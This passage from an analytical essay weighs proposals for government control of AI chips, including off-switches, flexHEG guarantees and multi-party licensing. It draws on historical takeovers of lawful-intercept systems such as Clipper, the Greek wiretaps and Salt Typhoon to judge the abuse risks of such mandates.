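Amodei also has a commercial interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Two days after the essay appeared, however, the export order hit Anthropic itself. Rozenshtein contrasted Amodei's safeguards with that order, which he called "standardless". He argued that if Washington means to switch models on and off, Congress should write a framework with clear standards and a defined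 process.

Amodei's proposal is less vulnerable to theft than the chip mandates. A foreign spy can't steal a government's legal authority to refuse a release, because that authority isn't a device or a key. To reverse a release, the government would rely on the developer's existing ability to withdraw its model. Of the three routes, theft is therefore the one this proposal opens least.

The other two remain, because legal limits bind only the government that wrote them. An American statute could forbid Washington from blocking a model out of political spite, but another government could still order the company to withdraw the model from that country's market. A later Congress could also widen the list of four risks, and a later president could appoint more compliant testers. A carefully drafted new power would not restrain the older ones either, so unless Congress also narrowed export-control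 law, an administration that found Amodei's procedure inconvenient could send another letter instead.

For the foreign half of this problem, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, reject AI-powered repression and share chips with one another while denying them to adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but until then the coalition would bind only the governments Americans worry about least.

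### What supporters deny and what they accept

These supporters can all accept premise 2 of the opposing argument, that a capability works for whoever controls it. Plan A depends on it, because each country's switch has to work against the other. For hosted models, supporters deny premise 1, that the company must build something new. They mostly accept premise 4, that nobody can guard a capability perfectly, and hope that having only a few well-guarded sites will keep the risk tolerable. Amodei accepts premise 5, that governments change, and relies on law and divided power to limit what the next government can do.

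Plan A goes furthest in accepting the engineers' conclusion. It would deliberately give a switch over American AI to China, which many in Washington would name as the least trustworthy jurisdiction. Its supporters think making the deal hold justifies this.

They have to deny premise 7, that the harm from misuse outweighs the good. Suppose a mandate lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *q* and raises the chance of serious government abuse by *r*. If the catastrophe would do harm *C* and the abuse harm *A*, the mandate is worth having when *q* × *C* is greater than *r* × *A*. For someone who thinks *C* could be human extinction, even a small *q* may be enough. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A is adopted, and he thinks every alternative is worse. Evidence about stolen keys alone would probably not change his mind.

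But the abuse could also be permanent. Kokotajlo's group fears global dictatorship as well as extinction, and Amodei warns that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. If *A* is anywhere near as large as *C*, a small *q* is no longer enough, and supporters need to show that the powers they want would prevent more disasters than they cause.

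## The case that design can keep a capability in the right hands

Supporters of AI mandates can also try to lower *r*, the added chance of abuse, by changing the capability itself. On this view, the fight over encryption showed the problem with crude designs such as key escrow, where the key works for anyone who holds it. Engineers could instead build a chip that accepts only a few kinds of order, or one that accepts no order until several parties have signed it.

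Some officials who want exceptional access dislike the crude designs too. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018), both technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called global key escrow under government control a "catastrophically dumb solution". They still wanted access to encrypted messages, and thought people could judge its safety only design by design.

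### A second processor beside the chip

The most ambitious proposal for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions passing in and out and sign statements about them with a secret key. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including that key, and a stricter setting would also permanently disable the AI chip.

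The simplest use is to prove claims about a training run. Suppose three chips share the arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its results. Other processors add up the receipts, and the final receipt certifies only that the total is below an agreed limit. A rival government could then check that a developer had kept to the limit without learning the exact total or how the model works. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), focuses on uses like this between states.

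The same hardware could enforce rules through firmware that blocks any training run above the limit or requires a signed licence for certain kinds of work. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a current licence for everything the chip does would amount to a remote off-switch. The power to write the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a quorum of states, meaning a minimum number that must agree.

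Dalrymple's original version protected owners better. Chips would have enforced internationally agreed rules without reporting anything, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Permanent limits on future rules would have stopped anyone from adding a reporting duty. By 2025, he and his three co-authors had concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. It would be very hard to define "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to reject one, and they saw little guarantee that the rule-makers would limit their own powers.

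### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building a single-purpose off-switch into AI chips. Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each control a small but essential part of its work. Each circuit would keep an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops doing its part and the chip no longer computes correctly.

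Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would therefore use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100 chip. With so many independent circuits, no single failure should unlock the chip.

Petrie's main guarantee is that nobody can run 10,000 or more chips without a licence. He also wants to ensure that nobody can use the circuits to block legitimate work or leak data. But he leaves open who would issue the licences, mentioning national regulators and the parties to an international agreement as options. This gap matters most for the problem of the least trustworthy jurisdiction, because whoever issues the licences decides which work is legitimate.

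### What engineers have built

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a consolidated research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had fabricated either of the two designs or tested it against physical attack. Ansari rates both designs as technically plausible, but multi-party control of training runs as only "speculative". These ratings rely on public literature, so chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

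Some of the technology this requires already exists. Nvidia's H100 has keys built in at the factory, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature and can provide verifiable evidence of its configuration. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers, and they do not protect the chip's operation from someone with physical access. Intel On Demand switches on processor features by licence. Researchers have also used existing secure hardware to prototype tests that hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

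The dedicated parts, the enclosure and the guarantee processor, are at an earlier stage. The second part of the ARIA study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), lists both as future projects. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began now, wide coverage would come between about 2032 and 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* concedes, older chips would keep running with few or no guarantees. Ansari advises legislators to fund the research and not to write laws as if the mechanisms already existed. This seems right, because a mandate that nobody can yet carry out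 would probably produce a hurried version with the off-switch but without the protections.

### Tamper resistance, narrow function and open inspection

Tamper resistance partly prevents people from gaining the capability through theft. Someone who steals or smuggles a chip should find it very hard to change the chip's rules or copy its secrets. In Petrie's main design, the chip contains no secret worth copying, because it can check a licence but cannot produce one. The issuer keeps the key that signs licences, so the chip's defences don't protect it. That key is what *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on sharing control over AI agents, calls "the locus of governance authority".

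Tamper resistance does not protect against legal demands or inheritance, and may make those routes more dangerous, since an off-switch that the owner cannot remove is more useful to whoever controls it. The Clipper Chip was also tamper-resistant, and its opponents still objected to who would hold the keys.

Experts disagree about how much tamper resistance is enough. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that even a determined state could not defeat, though they accept that early versions may fall short. Ansari rejects that standard and thinks it would be enough if tampering cost companies and criminals more than compliance, and if tampering by a state left evidence for inspectors to find, much as in nuclear inspections. Even a capable state would struggle to attack thousands of chips one at a time, so Ansari worries more about a state secretly altering the design before the chips leave the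 factory.

There may be a cheaper way to protect chips already in data centres. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes monitoring the communication links around existing hardware. Based on a three-week study, it predicts that simple enclosures, sensors and surprise inspections in guarded buildings could give the defenders the advantage. The parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, not counting the guards and inspectors.

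Narrow function instead limits what anyone gains from controlling the capability. It therefore helps on all three routes, though it closes none of them. If a chip can only confirm that it is in a permitted region, a foreign court, a thief and the next president can learn only that from it. The company can also truthfully say that the chip does nothing more.

Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEGs that only verify claims, and enforce nothing, would give states no new power of coercion. That may be slightly too optimistic. A government could order owners to produce proofs of those claims, and it would probably do so more often once the proofs were cheap and reliable.

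The larger difficulty is that keeping a flexHEG's function narrow conflicts with keeping it flexible. Authorities are supposed to be able to change the rules as new dangers appear, so any update could broaden what the chip does. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install new firmware about every three months or stop working. The people who sign the updates would then have something close to an off-switch, because they could disable chips by withholding them, however modest the current rules were.

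Engineers could build in some limits that updates could not change. In *Resourced Authority*, the hardware sets a ceiling that no licence can exceed. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "bill of rights" for chips, under which small clusters and certain approved tasks could keep running after a licence expired. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in those permanent permissions. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes slowing a chip by degrees where other designs would stop it. This would make some misuse less damaging, but somebody would still control the chip's speed.

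Open inspection lets outsiders read the designs and source code, and take sample chips apart to check that they match. It guards against hidden functions, whether a thief, a corrupt employee or the maker's own government put them there. According to Landau's *Exceptional Access* (2018), cryptographers have held since 1883 that any system with many users should be public, because its details will probably leak anyway. But inspection does little about a capability that everyone knows is there. If the published design includes a licence requirement, inspection will simply confirm that it is there, and a customer who dislikes it can only decline to buy.

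### Multi-party control: an illustration

Requiring several signatures can, in principle, block all three routes. A court can compel the party in its own country, a thief can steal one key and a new government can inherit one vote, but none of them can act alone. How well this works depends on how many signatures are needed and what happens if they are not obtained.

Suppose that three independent parties must all approve a large training run, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. The chance that all three do so is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. Now suppose that the run is harmless and each party has a 5% chance of withholding an approval it ought to give. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. These percentages are invented, but the trade-off is real, and changing the number of signatures shifts the risk from one kind of mistake to the other:

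| Approvals needed | Chance that a wrongful approval succeeds | Chance that a needed approval fails |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 14% | 0.01% |

The 0.01% figure also depends heavily on the three parties being independent. If there is a 1% chance that something corrupts all three together, such as pressure from a powerful ally or a flaw in shared software, the chance of a wrongful approval rises to about 1%, roughly 80 times higher. Anyone who feared a government would not consider three of its agencies independent.

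For an off-switch, the default matters as much as the number of signatures. A chip that runs on a renewable licence stops unless someone renews it. According to Petrie and colleagues, an owner could keep a "stop" message from reaching the chip, so an off-switch is reliable only if the chip needs regular permission to continue. But this design also lets anyone who can block renewal stop the chip.

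If all three parties must sign each renewal, the 14% in the table becomes the chance that chips doing lawful work stop on a given renewal date. With four renewals a year and the same odds each time, the chance of at least one such stop in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A government that wants to use the switch as a weapon can do so alone by refusing to sign. Plan A lets either the United States or China halt the chips, which amounts to requiring both to approve.

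Petrie and colleagues also allow for the opposite rule, under which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. A wrongful stop would require all of them to refuse, but a single careless or corrupt government could license a dangerous run. A hospital that depends on its chips would prefer this rule, while someone afraid of a runaway training project would prefer unanimity. The same chip could require unanimity for the largest training runs and only one signature for ordinary work. The "bill of rights" would also help by making an expired licence less damaging.

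Nobody has worked out multi-party control in detail. Ansari found no prototype of it and listed the unanswered questions, including who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them doesn't respond.

### Can a chip single out dangerous uses?

The safeguards would matter less if a chip could block dangerous work without restricting or monitoring anything else. One specialist, who played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls, spent many months looking for a mechanism that could do this and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

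The specialist reasons partly by comparison with uranium, which in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Governments can control the uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips, however, are general-purpose, so strictly controlling what they do means intruding on the people and businesses that use them. The specialist still supports some export controls and customer identity checks, but thinks severe controls on chips could help create a permanent authoritarian society.

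Petrie and colleagues concede much of this. If someone uses a chip to look for flaws in a computer system, the computation doesn't show whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them. *Resourced Authority* likewise leaves it to people and institutions outside the chip to determine whether anyone was harmed. Because the chip can't settle such questions, owners have to share some information with an authority and lose the complete privacy of Dalrymple's original version.

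A failed search does not prove that no mechanism exists, but the burden of proof is now on those who hope for one. A cruder option is a chip that counts operations and stops at a limit, which would not require anyone to judge the owner's intentions. Signed receipts could keep most other details private. But the limit would also stop harmless large projects and miss dangerous small models, which Ansari notes can pose serious risks well below current thresholds. It would do much less than a mechanism that could detect danger, though it is probably safer to give to a government.

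### Designs for lawful surveillance

Encryption researchers have been working on the same problem for longer. Some of their designs, which they call lawful-surveillance protocols, let officials read particular data only under conditions that both cryptography and law enforce.

Levy and Robinson offered six principles for judging access to encrypted services. Officials should have a legitimate need and legal authority, and should choose the least intrusive method. Investigators should keep up with technology and shouldn't expect to get all the data they want. Access should never be unlimited, and a person at the company should take part in each request, which limits how many the company can handle. Access should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users. The process should also be transparent, with expert review and probably some public audit. The British government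 used the principles to frame its dealings with industry, according to the *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office*.

These principles cover narrow function and open inspection quite well. Britain applies multi-party control by requiring both a minister and an independent judge to approve the use of the most intrusive powers. This is a real check within Britain, but a foreign customer may see the two as no more than officials of the same state.

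Levy and Robinson also suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to an encrypted chat or call, leaving the encryption in place. Landau praised the principles and wanted American police to adopt them, but thought this proposal failed the principles' tests of security and trust. The company would have to hide from users who was in their conversation, which end-to-end encryption is meant to rule out, and the more complex software would be more likely to contain errors. *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* (Franklin and Thompson, 2019) is a response from 47 signatories, including 23 civil society organisations.

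*Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) surveys several academic designs, which are more inventive. Stefan Savage's design keeps the key to a locked phone on the phone itself. To unlock it, police must seize the phone, keep it for a set period and get the manufacturer's help. The phone also displays a notice that someone has tried to unlock it. This design makes remote mass surveillance impractical, and a thief who robbed the manufacturer would still need the phones.

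"Judge, jury and encryptioner" describes a scheme that spreads the decision more widely. A group of custodians, such as courts, charities and universities, must approve a request. Police must then find randomly chosen citizens and physically obtain their devices to complete the approval. The scheme would fail, as the paper acknowledges, if the police could secretly coerce all the custodians or routinely silence the citizens. That is a realistic possibility in a worse-governed country.

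Another design, ARLEAS, requires a judge's authorisation and an entry in a public ledger before police can decrypt a message. A corrupt judge and corrupt police could still abuse it together, but they would leave a public record. "Crumple zones" rely on cost instead. Anyone could break the encryption after spending hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars upfront, then between a thousand and a million dollars for each further break. This would deter ordinary criminals and discourage mass surveillance, but it would not stop an untrustworthy government that could afford it.

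Monteiro reports that researchers on both sides agree that none of these designs is ready for the billions of people who own smartphones, but his main argument would hold even if one were. Opponents of exceptional access usually argue that it makes everyone less secure. If that were their only objection, a sufficiently secure design would resolve it, and legislators could offset a small remaining risk by restricting phone searches to the most serious crimes. Monteiro thinks opponents would still object, and that the security argument doesn't explain why. He adds that some of them accept government hacking, which also carries security risks.

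A critic could reply that stricter search laws don't deter a foreign spy who steals the new capability, and Monteiro grants that some of the danger exists whether or not police ever use it. But this doesn't refute his central point that these systems would impose a structure for surveillance on everyone, including people nobody suspects of anything, and that they change who holds power over whom. He doesn't offer a full account of privacy to replace the one based on security.

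Even a perfectly secure AI off-switch would likewise leave its users dependent on someone else's permission, which is the complaint Europeans make about American control of their critical systems.

### When the government controls the manufacturer

Levy and Robinson thought that companies shouldn't have to judge foreign governments. Under their proposal, the country whose laws govern the company would set minimum standards for privacy and oversight, and the company would accept orders only from governments that met them. This could exclude many governments that a company would not want to serve. But the company's own government would decide which others qualify, so the proposal doesn't help anyone who trusts that government least.

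Design can limit what a government can do to chips that customers already own, but it cannot stop the government from lawfully ordering a company to design its next chip differently. If a chip has no off-switch and accepts no forced updates, a later order cannot add an off-switch remotely, as with the GPS satellites built without a way to degrade their signal. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea would be to use flexHEGs for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners choose to make, and with no mechanism for forced updates. Ruling out forced updates would give up the quick response to new dangers that attracted many of the idea's supporters.

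For chips that do enforce rules, the best protection is to require signatures from governments that don't answer to one another. Petrie's off-switch has the keys for checking licences built permanently into the chip, so a new government could not quietly substitute its own keys in chips already sold. It could still take over an office that holds one of the matching signing keys, and if all of those offices were in its country, it could take over every one.

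Foreign signatories would also need to know that the chip really required their signatures. Petrie and colleagues imagine rival states sharing design documents and source code, questioning each design choice and monitoring the factories. The United States would have to show Chinese experts how the security of American AI chips worked while it is trying to keep the best of those chips out of China.

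Even then, a country that can make its own chips could leave the arrangement by producing new ones without the controls. Petrie and colleagues accept this, and report a simple model of when states would stay. It suggests that an agreement could hold if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, if an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning was worth less than 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

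A rough calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If the existing balance is worth 1, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, then a state with a 75% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe would get about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01, from breaking the agreement. That is almost the same as the value of keeping it. If the state's chance of winning rose to 90%, breaking the agreement would be worth about 1.2, so a great deal depends on how quickly the other governments would notice.

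## Have outsiders taken over access built for governments?

Outsiders have taken over access built for governments several times, and in the best-documented case they tapped a prime minister's phone. In almost every public case, though, the intruders got into the network by some means other than the capability built for the police. Once inside, they usually used that capability as a tool or copied the records that came with it. Retellings tend to confuse how the intruders got in with what they used or took once inside. The distinction matters because a mandate can give intruders much more to gain from a break-in without making the break-in easier, and the two problems need different remedies.

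### What was wrong with the Clipper Chip

The favorite example of opponents of AI mandates is the Clipper Chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. No outsider took over the access it gave the government. At the start of each encrypted call, the chip sent a copy of that call's key, locked so that only the government could unlock it. To do so, agents needed both halves of another key, each held by a separate escrow agency, so Clipper already had a simple form of multi-party control.

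No law required anyone to use Clipper. The government relied on its own spending and on export rules that treated strong encryption as a munition, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). After AT&T announced a telephone encryption device without escrow, officials persuaded the company to put Clipper in it and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices at more than $1,000 each.

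Matt Blaze was then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system, gave him a card containing a close relative of the chip and agreed to let him publish his findings. In 1994 he showed a weakness in the safeguard meant to ensure that every device sent the government a usable copy of its key. A user could bypass the safeguard and send a worthless copy while still getting full-strength encryption.

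The flaw therefore let users escape government surveillance but did not let anyone else listen to them. NIST, the US standards agency, had an obvious motive for stressing this in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, but it could quote Blaze's own draft, which said that none of his methods "permit an attacker to discover the contents of encrypted traffic". NIST also played down the flaw's practical importance, arguing that the workaround was too slow for ordinary phone calls and that a criminal could buy a different encryption product. Blaze later thought the barrier had been very low.

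Nvidia's August 2025 statement against kill switches cites flaws in Clipper that malicious parties could have used to tamper with it. Blaze's discovery supports the warning that a mandated control may fail to bind the people it targets while still burdening everyone else. The AI equivalent would be a smuggler whose chips evade a location check, rather than Beijing taking over the check. Blaze's discovery does not show that Clipper's flaws put users' conversations at risk, although a reader could easily take Nvidia's statement that way.

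Clipper is also poor evidence about whether escrowed keys would be stolen. No theft from the escrow agencies is publicly known, but AT&T's device was the only full product and the government had dropped the chip by 1996, so there was never much to steal. Blaze thinks a successful Clipper would have produced a growing database of keys that spies would have targeted. He thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because it needed special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free.

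He also asked what the police had lost. In 2010, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 reported wiretaps, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Phones and messaging apps did not yet encrypt everything by default, so these figures are a poor guide to the present, but they suggest that officials in 1993 overestimated how soon they would need Clipper.

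### The Greek wiretaps

In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the Greek case from parliamentary testimony and technical records. In early August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software in three telephone exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The software sent copies of about 100 people's calls, along with the callers' locations, to other mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

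Vodafone removed the software on March 8, 2005, so the tapping lasted about seven months. The ten months given in some accounts is too long even counting from June 2004, when the first of the listeners' phones was registered.

The exchanges, made by the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, had a built-in function that could send the police copies of calls, and the intruders used it. To reach it, they needed rare expertise in Ericsson's software and either remote access to the exchanges or help from an insider. Investigators never established which of the two they had, or who was responsible.

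Greek law may not have required the wiretapping function, though opponents of exceptional access usually imply that it did. Ericsson's wiretapping system consisted of a function inside the exchange that copied calls and an optional management program in which the operator's staff entered each warrant. Vodafone had not bought the program and received the copying function in a general software upgrade in early 2003. The Greek decree on procedures for lawful interception took effect on March 10, 2005, two days after Vodafone removed the hidden software. Ericsson presumably shipped the function because operators in many other countries needed it.

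A supporter of better design could fairly say that Vodafone had the capability without its main safeguard. With both parts installed, an auditor could have checked the list of active taps against the list of warrants. That might not have been enough, since the intruders also kept their targets off the exchange's official list. It seems more worrying for AI chips that a capability designed for lawful use ended up at a company with no reason to watch it, in a country whose rules for it were not yet in force. A control built into every exported chip would end up in many places with the same problems.

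Ericsson's equipment was probably not unusually bad. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told the security researcher Susan Landau that the agency had found security problems in every wiretap-ready switch it tested for the US Defense Department. This account is second-hand, and the details are not public. It also lacks a comparison group, and the NSA's testers are so good at finding flaws that they might have found some in every switch without a wiretap function too. Finding a flaw in a test doesn't show that anyone exploited it in the field.

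### Insiders in Italy and a list at Google

Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia spied on some 6,000 people. It is uncertain how much of this involved the systems that the company ran for court-ordered wiretaps. The criminal case centred on secret files about the targets, and an employee can fill such a file from phone records without listening to any calls. The spying was the kind of betrayal by trusted staff that the 1997 paper on key recovery had warned about, and it lasted longer than any of the known break-ins.

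In the intrusion that Google disclosed in January 2010, Chinese agents instead got into the company's database of surveillance targets, "presumably for counterintelligence purposes", according to Abelson and colleagues. A spy who learns that the FBI has a court order for his email account can stop using it or use it to mislead the FBI.

It is not publicly known how long the hackers had access to the database. They did not use it to tap anyone's messages, and it was not a backdoor in the ordinary sense. Any company that answers court orders has to keep some record of them, whether or not the law also regulates how it designs its products. This danger would therefore have remained even if every proposal for exceptional access had been defeated.

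### Salt Typhoon

The Salt Typhoon hack comes closest of these cases to a test of a mandate. Salt Typhoon is a group of Chinese state-backed hackers who broke into American phone and internet companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires such companies to design their networks so that the police can carry out lawful wiretaps. When the intrusions became public in autumn 2024, the first reports said the hackers were only "possibly" inside the systems that handle wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024).

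The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later said in a joint statement that the hackers had taken customers' call records, the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests". The FBI (2025) repeated this in an April 2025 appeal for tips. That wording leaves open whether the hackers copied the information from the wiretap systems themselves. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) is more direct, reporting that they got into at least nine companies and their systems for handling legal requests over two years.

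So the hackers very probably did enter systems that CALEA requires. But none of these accounts describes those systems as the hackers' point of entry. A senior FBI official said the hackers had "much broader" aims than the wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) describes the campaign as part of a longer pattern of Chinese attacks on the telecommunications sector, which holds many kinds of valuable data.

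The networks were also weak for reasons unconnected with wiretapping. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). CISA kept the report from the public for four years. One weakness it identified was an old signalling system that phone companies use to exchange information. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used this system for some early reconnaissance, but not to get in.

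Without CALEA, then, the hackers would probably still have broken in and stolen the call records. Because of the law, they could also steal information about whom the United States was watching, which may have been the most valuable thing on the network for a foreign intelligence service. CALEA also covers court-ordered surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, and the official would not tell reporters which of the foreign-intelligence systems the hackers had reached.

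Salt Typhoon, or others working much like it, may still have access. In August 2025, CISA and its partners in several countries reported that Chinese state hackers, whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's, were seeking long-term access to critical networks across continents (CISA, 2025).

In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, ruled that CALEA itself required carriers to secure their networks. Three trade associations asked it to reconsider. Ten months later, the FCC (2025) rescinded the ruling, in an order that still cited Salt Typhoon's infiltration of at least eight companies. CALEA's requirement that carriers be ready for wiretaps, now three decades old, remains in force. Legislators who accept a new capability because it comes with strict security rules should probably expect the capability to outlast some of those rules.

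### The FBI's own network

In 2026, intruders got into the government's own systems. On February 17, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Officials told Congress that the intruders had bypassed the bureau's controls through a vendor, a commercial internet provider.

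The breach of an FBI system exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets, according to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The system held records of whom the targets had been in contact with, but not of what they had said. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident" in March. The press suspected China, but the department's notice to Congress did not name a culprit or describe the full extent of the breach.

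These intruders didn't get in through a company's backdoor either. But the case bears directly on premise 4 of the argument against mandates, that nobody can guard such a capability perfectly for years. The data collected through any form of exceptional access eventually goes to an agency like the FBI, and a phone company with flawless security could not have prevented this breach. In November 2026 the bureau was investigating an apparent hack of another of its systems, a national database for law enforcement, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database, AP Source Says* (2026). The FBI has to protect that database too, although it is unrelated to mandated access.

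Most of these cases involved carelessness. Vodafone Greece destroyed logs and visitor records that might have identified the intruders, and American officials failed to act on a warning. Better-designed systems would surely have stopped some of the attacks. But premise 4 is about what happens over decades, and organisations with budgets to cut and other things to worry about normally fail through carelessness.

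### Ciphers weakened on purpose

Governments have also weakened encryption itself, which leaves no store of keys to steal. In the 1990s, US export rules kept companies such as Microsoft and Netscape from using strong encryption in their web browsers, as Abelson and colleagues describe. The companies shipped weaker "export-grade" ciphers that American intelligence could presumably break. The US government relaxed the rules in 2000, but much software continued to support the old ciphers. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could make some modern browsers and websites use them.

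This case is the clearest exception to the general pattern, because the mandated weakness itself could have let outsiders in. The researchers demonstrated the danger but did not catch anyone exploiting it. The case matters for AI mainly because it shows how long a mandated weakness can last. Fifteen years after the legal reason for this one had gone, engineers were still removing it from software, which they can update. They could not remove a control that is physically part of a chip.

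The second case is Dual_EC, a method of producing the random numbers that encryption depends on. NIST made it a standard in 2006, though no law forced companies to use it. Cryptographers soon pointed out that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the standard might also hold a secret that let them predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had this secret.

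Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in its firewalls with numbers it had chosen itself. In 2012, unidentified intruders replaced those numbers in Juniper's code with different ones. From then until Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had discovered the change, the intruders could probably read its customers' encrypted traffic.

The intruders had to get into Juniper's code by some other route, so Dual_EC was again something they used after breaking in. But it was exceptionally convenient, because the method already gave a possible advantage to whoever picked its numbers, and a small change could transfer that advantage to someone else. Customers would have noticed nothing, since their firewalls worked as before. Ansari fears that a state might secretly alter an AI chip before it leaves the factory. That would be the same problem in hardware, where the change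 would be harder to find.

### The cases nobody hears about

All of this evidence comes from systems that failed. Newspapers do not report on wiretap systems that go a year without a break-in, and nobody has published a count of how many wiretap systems exist, so these cases cannot give a failure rate. American police alone carried out thousands of wiretaps a year during this period, most of them presumably without foreign spies listening in.

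Secrecy also distorts the record in the other direction. The Greek intruders exposed themselves when an update to their own software accidentally blocked some text messages, which set off an automatic fault report. If the update had worked, the tapping might have continued for years and never become public. Governments also keep information from the public. CISA withheld its report on the phone networks, and the Justice Department asked members of Congress to keep its notice about the FBI breach confidential. Successful defenses are just as hard to see, because an agency that foils an attack on its wiretap systems has good reasons not to describe how.

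The yearly risk of a takeover can be roughly estimated from five known cases in thirty years: Greece, Italy, Google, the FBI, and Salt Typhoon, counted as a single case. If there were 1,000 surveillance systems throughout that period and every takeover became public, the yearly rate would be 5 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.02% per system. If there were only 100 systems and nine in ten takeovers stayed secret, it would be 50 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7%.

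| Assumption | Yearly rate per system | Chance of at least one failure among 20 holders in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 systems, every takeover public | 0.02% | 3% |
| 100 systems, one takeover in ten public | 1.7% | 97% |

The numbers of systems and the share of secret takeovers are invented, but both rows are consistent with the public record. The 1% rate used earlier to illustrate the risk from many holders lies between their rates. Counting each of the nine companies that Salt Typhoon entered would raise both rates. The record is good evidence that takeovers happen and that capable states think surveillance systems are worth attacking, but it is almost useless for estimating how likely a particular new system is to be taken over.

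### A power that companies hold anyway

Companies already guard signing keys that work much like master keys. Phones, computers and many chips install an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature, so whoever controls the signing key can, in principle, change the software on all of them. Software companies have accepted this risk for decades, and a supporter of AI mandates might reasonably ask why a key that signs licences for AI chips would be much worse.

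A signing key is easier to protect than a store of escrowed keys. The company decides when to use it, can keep it offline, and can require several employees to approve each use. A chip licence renewed every few months would leave time for the same precautions, so in this respect it is much more like a signing key than like Clipper.

Attackers have exploited the signing of software updates. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had planted code in network-management software from SolarWinds, an American company. SolarWinds had unwittingly signed the code and sent it to about 18,000 customers, so the attackers never needed to steal its signing key. In 2022, hackers published signing certificates they had stolen from Nvidia, and criminals used them to make malicious programs look genuine. The industry kept using signed updates after both attacks, and it was right to, because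 updates repair security flaws and most devices would be less safe without them.

An off-switch has no such benefit for the chip's owner, who bears the added risk while any good it does goes to the public at large. A company can also redesign a signing arrangement that it decides has become too dangerous, whereas a company under a legal mandate would have to persuade the legislature first.

### From reading to stopping and locating

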